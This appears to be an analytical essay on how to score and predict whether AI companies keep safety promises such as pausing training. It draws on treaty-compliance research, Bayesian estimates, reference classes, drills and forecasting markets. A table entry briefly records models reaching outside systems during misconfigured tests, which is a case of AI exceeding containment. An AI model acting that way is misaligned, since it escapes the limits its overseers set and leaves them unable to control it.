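A treaty binds a state even after the government that signed it has left office, so the record should attribute a breach to the state. It should also name who made the promise and who was in charge when it came due. The American score on the 2024 G7 pledges, for example, fell after a change of president. Compliance with the IMF's rules on payments also appears to depend on whether a country's executive has moved to the left or right.

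Some promises are more likely than others to survive a change of leader. Chayes and Chayes describe how the American position on a treaty to protect the ozone layer needed clearance from a long list of departments and agencies. A promise made that way has supporters throughout the government and soon becomes part of its routines, unlike a president's remark at a summit. The same is probably true of companies. A testing rule that engineers follow before every release is likely to outlast the chief executive who announced it, but a promise made in an interview may not.

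A company may promise something that its parent or subsidiary controls. For example, a laboratory might promise not to release a dangerous model, and its parent company might then move the model to another division, which releases it. Both could deny breaking a promise, the laboratory because it didn't release the model and the parent because it never made the promise. To prevent this, a scorer should ask on the day of the promise who has the power to carry it out. If the parent approved the promise or let the laboratory speak for the whole group, the scorer should hold the parent to it. Otherwise, the scorer should record the promise as the laboratory's alone and note that the parent is not bound.

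As a related fix, Wang and colleagues recommend that future agreements address each commitment to named companies or to a particular stage of the supply chain. A promise to guard a model's weights, for instance, means little from a company that only builds products on other companies' models.

### Partial remedies

#### Comparison with non-signatories

The most obvious way to tell whether a promise mattered is to compare companies that made it with companies that didn't. In the Future of Life Institute's index, five of the seven companies that signed the Seoul commitments have published a safety framework, and neither of the two that didn't sign has. The difference, 71% against 0%, looks like a large effect.

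However, the two non-signatories, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, are both Chinese. The only Chinese signatory in the index, Z.ai, has no framework either, and all the American and European companies signed. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of signing from the effect of being based in China, and none of the other signatories among the nine companies can be matched with a non-signatory from the same country.

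Even large samples can mislead. Braumoeller and colleagues recount a dispute over an experiment with 30,000 voters in New Haven, Connecticut. One researcher used matching to argue that telephone calls had raised turnout by five points. The original experimenters then applied his technique to people nobody had called, comparing those who had been on the list to receive a call with those who had not. Being on the list should have made no difference, but the technique showed a gap of 5.6 points.

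Scorers can use the same check. If companies that signed the White House commitments are ahead of other companies on the practices they promised, the scorer should also compare the two groups on practices that nobody promised. A similar lead on both would suggest that the signatories are more careful, or publish more, and that the promise did little to cause the lead.

#### Before and after

A scorer can also record when each practice began. Anthropic published its first safety framework in 2023, before it signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, so the commitments can't have caused that framework. At most they gave Anthropic another reason to keep one. xAI apparently had only a draft when the Seoul deadline arrived, and since it produced that draft just in time, it was probably responding to the deadline.

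The scorer has to start the comparison early enough to include changes made in preparation for signing. Countries began to lift their restrictions years before they signed Article VIII, and a company may change its practices while it is still negotiating a pledge. Later events can also make it harder to tell why a company acted. Since California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, a large developer may be following its framework because it promised to or because the law requires it.

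#### Recording the cause separately

Scorers can best reduce misattribution by recording the outcome, who made the decision and the most likely cause in separate fields for every entry.

| Event | Outcome | Who decided | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a safety framework by the Seoul deadline | Kept | Anthropic | A policy it adopted before the promise |
| xAI finishes its framework after the deadline | Kept late | xAI | Probably the promise |
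| Fable 5 becomes unavailable | No breach, unless Anthropic had promised access without exceptions | US government | A government order |
| Models reach outside systems during misconfigured tests | Broken, for any developer that had promised containment | The contractor for the set-up, each developer for supervision | The contractor's mistake; the developers' share is unknown |
| The American score on the 2024 G7 pledges falls | Lower compliance | The new administration | Probably the change of president |

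"Unknown" should be an acceptable answer in the last column, and an honest scorer will use it often. The main danger of recording causes is that scorers may find excuses for the companies they like. They should decide whether a promise was kept before they record why, and a sympathetic cause should never lead them to score a broken promise as kept. A scorer who accepts a contractor's mistake as the explanation for a breach should be equally willing to credit a kept promise to a government order, a lack of opportunity to break it, or self-interest.

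## Predicting from few and unlike cases

Suppose a company has kept all three of its promises that have come due. The government with the training-run question wants to know how likely the company is to keep the next one. The answer can't be 100%, because a company that keeps only half its promises would still keep three in a row one time in eight.

### What three kept promises show

A better estimate starts with an imaginary large group of companies whose rates of promise-keeping are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, an assumption statisticians call a *uniform prior*. Each company makes three promises, and we remove every company that breaks any of them. This leaves 12.5% of the companies that keep half their promises and 73% of those that keep nine in ten. The remaining companies keep 80% of their promises on average. Pierre-Simon Laplace found a shortcut to this figure, which is to add one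 to the number of promises kept and two to the number made, giving (3 + 1) / (3 + 2) = 80%.

A company that has kept three promises out of three could be very dependable, or it could break more than half its promises. The share of such companies that keep their promises at a rate below *p* is *p*⁴, so the 95% interval runs from about 40% to 99%, with 2.5% of the companies below it and 2.5% above.

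A government might instead want assurance that the company breaks fewer than one promise in twenty. If the company breaks exactly one in twenty, its chance of keeping two in a row is 0.95 × 0.95, and its chance of keeping 59 in a row is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. For 58 in a row, the chance is 5.1%. So the government would need to see 59 promises kept without a breach to exclude a breach rate above 5% with 95% confidence. Quality Digest, a trade magazine, gives the same number for manufacturers who test a sample of parts and find no faults.

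Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench*, derive the general formula for small medical trials in which no patient suffers the side effect. For 95% confidence and *n* tests, it is:

highest rate the record leaves open = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Promises tested, all kept | Highest breach rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
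| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |

A single breach raises the number of tests needed from 59 to 93. Short records are more useful for ruling out very bad conduct. In Carter and Woolson's example, up to 31% of patients on a cancer drug permanently lose some hearing. If seven patients take an additional treatment and none loses any hearing, researchers can be 90% confident that the rate with the treatment is below 31%. Similarly, a few kept promises can show that a company doesn't habitually break them, but not that it is dependable.

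These calculations assume that outsiders notice every breach. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers to ask how thoroughly a trial's researchers looked for harm when the trial reports none. If outsiders notice only half of a company's breaches, the government needs 119 tests without a known breach instead of 59.

The tests also have to be independent. Each signatory of the White House Accord has five undertakings due by the end of January 2027. The same executives will decide about all five within a few weeks, with the same officials watching, so keeping all five would be little more evidence of reliability than keeping one.

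### Twenty cheap promises

More cases would narrow these ranges, but only for promises like the ones already tested. A steadfast developer, for example, might keep 99% of its easy promises and would also keep a very hard one, such as a promise to halt its most profitable system. An opportunist might be slightly careless and keep 95% of its easy promises, but it would break the very hard one. An outsider who knows only that a company has kept twenty out of twenty easy promises wants to tell which kind of developer it is.

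A steadfast developer would achieve that record 82% of the time (0.99²⁰) and an opportunist 36% of the time (0.95²⁰), a ratio of 2.3 to 1. Someone who initially thought the company was 50% likely to be steadfast should now think it about 70% likely (2.3 / 3.3). That leaves a 30% chance that the company would break the promise that matters most.

Even this small gain depends on the opportunist being careless. If both developers always keep promises that are easy to keep, we can't tell from the record which one the company is, however many promises it contains. An opportunist that knows people are tracking its record also has good reason to be careful. If it keeps 99.5% of its easy promises, a perfect record is very slight evidence that the company is the opportunist.

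A promise that is moderately hard to keep would be more informative. If the steadfast developer keeps such promises 90% of the time and the opportunist 30%, one kept promise triples the odds that a developer is steadfast, which raises them more than all twenty easy ones did together. Nobody knows the real percentages for any company, but a scorer can still ask whether an opportunist would probably have broken each kept promise.

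### Do observers learn from past conduct?

Scholars of international relations have long disagreed about whether backing down in one crisis makes others doubt a state's resolve in the next. Nearly all the evidence is about whether observers believe that past conduct predicts future conduct, rather than whether it does.

During the Cold War, Thomas Schelling argued that if the United States failed to answer Soviet probes in one place, it would invite bolder ones elsewhere. In *Reputation and international politics* (1996), Mercer used a series of crises before the First World War to argue that a reputation isn't worth fighting for. He drew on a theory from social psychology that people tend to explain conduct they dislike by the other side's character, and conduct they welcome by the circumstances. So when an adversary backs down, its opponents attribute this to the situation and don't expect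 it to back down again. If people judge companies the same way, critics of an AI company will attribute its kept promises to circumstances and its breaches to character, whatever the real reasons were.

Press's 2001 doctoral thesis, *What causes credibility?*, reached a similar conclusion from American and British archives on the Berlin and Cuba crises. Between 1958 and 1962 the Soviet Union repeatedly made threats and backed down, yet American and British officials took its threats increasingly seriously. They worried constantly about their own countries' reputations but didn't use the Soviet record to judge Soviet threats. *The Credibility of Power* (Press, 2004) found the same among German leaders in the 1930s, who believed British and French threats while the military balance favoured the Allies and dismissed them once it favoured Germany.

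Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2015), in *Revisiting Reputation*, answered the sceptics with a statistical study of 2,332 militarised disputes between 1816 and 2001. For each pair of countries in each year, they recorded whether one started a dispute with the other and whether the target had recently given in to anyone without using force. A country that gave in scored 1 the next year, 0.9 the year after, and so on down to 0 after a decade.

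A country that had given in the year before was more than twice as likely to face a new challenge as one that had not given in for ten years. This estimate controls for military strength, distance, alliances and the target's number of recent disputes. Excluding the country the target had given in to reduced the increase from over 100% to about 60%, so other countries also seem to have drawn conclusions from the target's giving in. Changing leaders made no clear difference.

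Winning appeared to make later challenges less likely. A country without a military victory in the past ten years was 50% more likely to face a challenge than one that had won the year before. This result is less secure because it disappears without the adjustment for the number of recent disputes.

The effect also depended on the issue. A country that had given in over territory was more than fifteen times as likely to face a new territorial challenge the next year. Giving in over something else had a much smaller and statistically insignificant effect on territorial challenges.

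Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo think Press missed the effect because he studied what leaders said during crises. By then, leaders have already used their opponent's record to estimate what it cares about, and they concentrate on new information. Before Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, for example, its foreign minister concluded from Suez and Rhodesia that Britain would not fight over a colonial possession. Anyone who studied only the weeks after the invasion would find no direct sign of that reasoning. But Britain did fight, so observers can rely on a record and still be wrong.

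Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo seem to have the better argument about observers, though their data can't fully exclude another explanation. Countries that give in may be growing weaker in ways that rivals can see. The result holds in a comparison of each pair of countries with itself over time, but this removes only constant differences.

Part of the disagreement is about words. Two writers in War on the Rocks, an online security magazine, cited research showing that countries that honour their alliances are in demand as partners and get better terms. A sceptic replying in the same magazine accepted that a state's past behaviour probably influences adversaries, and rejected only the simple version of the argument, that the United States must intervene in one country to be able to coerce another.

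None of this research shows whether a state that gives in once is more likely to give in again. It is also mostly about willingness to fight, and Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo leave open how far reputations for honesty and reliability carry over from one setting to another. A scorer can still learn from both sides. Records on the same issue deserve more weight than records on other issues, and a report on a company's record should also estimate what the company would lose by halting now, since present incentives may matter more than the past.

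### Which cases resemble a promise to halt?

AI companies have paused under pressure too rarely to provide a reference class, so anyone predicting whether one will halt a profitable system has to use cases from elsewhere.

| Reference class | What it shares with a promise to halt | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Defence pacts | Keeping the promise can be extremely costly, and the test may come suddenly. | An aggressor chooses when to test the promise, and everyone can see whether an army fights. |
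| Arms control | An actor gives up something powerful that a rival may secretly keep. | The other party can retaliate, and missiles are easier to count than training runs. |
| Product recalls | A company gives up revenue because its product is dangerous. | The harm has often already happened, and a regulator can usually force a recall. |
| Earlier corporate pledges | The same kind of actor makes the promise and can usually rewrite it. | Few pledges would cost as much to keep, and many never face a test. |

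The class of past cases chosen for comparison can determine the prediction. Even among defence pacts, states honoured 61% of those tested before 1945 and 14% of those tested afterwards.

How encouraging product recalls seem depends on which example one considers. Johnson & Johnson recalled about 31 million bottles of the painkiller Tylenol in 1982 after someone poisoned capsules and seven people died. General Motors began recalling cars with faulty ignition switches in 2014, about a decade after some of its engineers learned of the problem. A list of recalls also leaves out every company that found a danger and kept selling, so it can't show how often companies withdraw dangerous products unless someone also counts the recalls that should have happened but didn't.

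Corporate pledges about AI are the closest match to a promised halt, but a count of kept and broken pledges leaves out those that companies withdrew. One example is the general pledge to pause in the old Anthropic policy that Williams and Freund describe. A government relying on a halt also has to allow for the chance that the promise will be withdrawn.

It therefore helps to predict separately whether the promise will still be in force when the danger comes and whether the company will then keep it. Corporate pledges are the better guide to whether the promise will still be in force, and defence pacts are the better guide to whether a company will keep it despite a large loss. If a government guesses that the promise has an even chance of surviving, the two rates for defence pacts would put the chance of a halt between 7% and 31%. That range is wide, but all of it is well below the 80% estimated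 from three kept promises.

Arms control is a better starting point for predicting whether a rival state will keep a promise, because the main problem there is finding out whether the state has stopped at all.

### Getting more from a short record

#### Pooling several actors

A *hierarchical model* estimates the rates of all the companies in a group together. It moves each company's rate towards the group average, and moves it further if the company has a short record. Suppose companies in a group keep 70% of their promises on average, and the variation between them implies that this average should count as much as ten promises of evidence. We then estimate each company's rate by adding seven kept and three broken promises to its record.

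| Invented company | Kept | Rate on its own | Pooled rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 3 of 3 | 100% | 10/13 = 77% |
| Birch | 18 of 20 | 90% | 25/30 = 83% |
| Cedar | No record | None | 7/10 = 70% |

Birch moves ahead of Ash, which seems right, since keeping 18 of 20 promises is better evidence of reliability than keeping 3 of 3. The model also gives an estimate for Cedar.

The figure of ten depends on how much the companies differ. If they differ so much that the average is worth only two promises, Ash and Birch both get 88%. A real model would estimate the average's weight from the companies' records, but six or nine companies with a few tested promises each provide too little data to estimate it well.

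Pooling can't provide information that none of the records contain. If every company in the group has kept only promises that were easy to keep, the model will estimate more precisely how often companies keep easy promises. Pooling will also make an unusually honest or dishonest company look more ordinary than it is.

#### Scoring costly steps along the way

A company that means to halt when necessary can prepare by giving someone other than the chief executive the authority to stop a training run, negotiating contracts that let it withdraw a model from customers, and admitting evaluators who are free to publish. Scorers can record these steps years before any halt. If a steadfast developer would take each step 80% of the time and an opportunist 40%, each step a developer takes doubles the odds that it is steadfast. Three independent steps would multiply the odds by 8 and raise the probability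 that it is steadfast from 50% to 89%.

However, the steps may not be independent. A company might take all three to impress investors or recruits, in which case the three together add little more evidence than one would.

FutureSearch's *Will Anthropic make a formal public ASL-4-equivalent capability-threshold determination*, a forecast apparently written by an AI system, gives some dated examples. It reports that in November 2026, Anthropic said in its amended prospectus that it had met its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, based on expected progress rather than what current models can do. Anthropic's published plans set a target of 1 January 2027 for comprehensive monitoring of its internal development, and 15 January for a framework on the pace of AI development. These goals are not binding commitments, but a scorer can check whether the company meets them and estimate what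 they cost.

Even steps that require large sacrifices are limited evidence. An opportunist will take them as long as it gives up less than it gains from being trusted, so they can't show what it would do when a halt means giving up more than that.

#### Tests with rising stakes

A regulator and a company could agree on a series of drills. The regulator would pick a day without warning, and the company would stop a small training run for an hour. Later it would stop a large one for a day, and then for a week. A company unwilling to accept even small disruptions would fail early, before anyone had relied on it for something important.

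Drills would also show whether the company can halt. The engineers may not know how to stop a large run without losing work, or the person with authority to stop it may be asleep. A sincere promise can fail for reasons like these, and practice would fix many of these problems.

Drills are much weaker evidence of willingness to halt. A company that halts in drills costing it $1 million, then $10 million, then $100 million has shown that it will give up $100 million in a drill, but not that it will give up $10 billion. An opportunistic company that understands the plan would pass every drill and keep going when the danger was real. The company also knows that a drill will end on schedule, while a real halt may not.

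#### Forecasts scored after the event

Another approach is to ask many people for a probability and later check how accurate they were. The usual measure is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If the event happens, a forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 and a forecast of 20% scores 0.64.

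Several forecasting sites have asked about AI companies pausing. Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing all* (2024) asked whether any of the three would pause all training runs above a certain size for safety reasons before 2026. At one point, 85 forecasters put the chance at 2.5%. By about October 2025, 129 forecasters put it at 0.1%.

Kalshi, an exchange where people bet on events, has a broader market that pays out if xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind pauses training of any model, or any other AI research, for safety reasons. In June 2026, Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons*, a page for trading the same market, showed a 13% chance of this happening before 2027. Much of the gap between the two forecasts probably comes from the wording, since one lab stopping one project is far more likely than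 a lab stopping every large run.

The wording also affects what counts as a pause. Anthropic's decision to start its next training run at least six weeks late might satisfy Kalshi's rule, but a strict judge might decide that a company can't pause a run that hasn't begun. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* gives a more extreme example, a market on whether Iran's Supreme Leader would lose power. Its rules included the case where he was "prevented from fulfilling his duties", which might cover missing a meeting because he was stuck in a lift.

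One question about a particular promise, *Will Anthropic's RSP security commitments (as of Oct. 28 2023) cause them*, asked whether those commitments would make the company pause scaling for at least a month. The estimate was 21% in a copy from February 2025 and 11% that October. The author planned to settle the question by agreement with Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic. The remaining 89% includes cases where the condition for pausing never occurs or the company withdraws the promise, so it isn't the probability of a breach.

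Other questions ask whether a commitment exists or will exist:

- jleibowich and will_aldred (2023), in *Will the listed AI companies/labs have merge and assist clauses*, asked about promises to stop competing with a careful rival that is close to building very advanced AI, and to help it instead. The answer for January 2025 was yes for OpenAI and no for Anthropic and Google DeepMind.
- The same two users asked in *Will the listed AI companies/labs create a board risk committee* whether the three companies would do so before 2025. Again, only OpenAI got a yes.
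- Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Meta, or Alphabet CEO pledge AI autonomy limits before 2027?* showed a 10% chance with 96 forecasters, down from 22% with 47.
- sandman (2025), in *Will any frontier model be released in 2029 without a third-party evaluation*, asked about evaluations of dangerous capabilities. The estimate was 60%.
- FutureSearch gives a 78% chance that before 21 May 2027, Anthropic will formally declare that a model has crossed one of its next thresholds, or activate the matching safeguards.

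To find out whether companies keep such promises, forecasters need conditional questions, such as "If this company announces that a model has crossed its halting threshold, will it stop training within 30 days?" These questions distinguish a broken promise from one that was never tested. But if the condition never occurs, the site has to cancel the question and nobody gets a score.

Forecasters have the same short records as everyone else, and scoring their forecasts can't quickly show who is best at predicting rare events. Suppose one forecaster gives a halt a 1% chance each year and another gives it 10%. Five years without a halt would favour the first by only 1.6 to 1. Kalshi bans employees of the four companies from trading, which is fair to other traders but excludes the people who know most about what those companies would do.

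Forecasting sites could score forecasters sooner by using promises with close deadlines, such as hiring an auditor by 31 December. But forecasters who are good at predicting whether companies will keep easy promises may be no better than anyone else at predicting whether a company would halt development.
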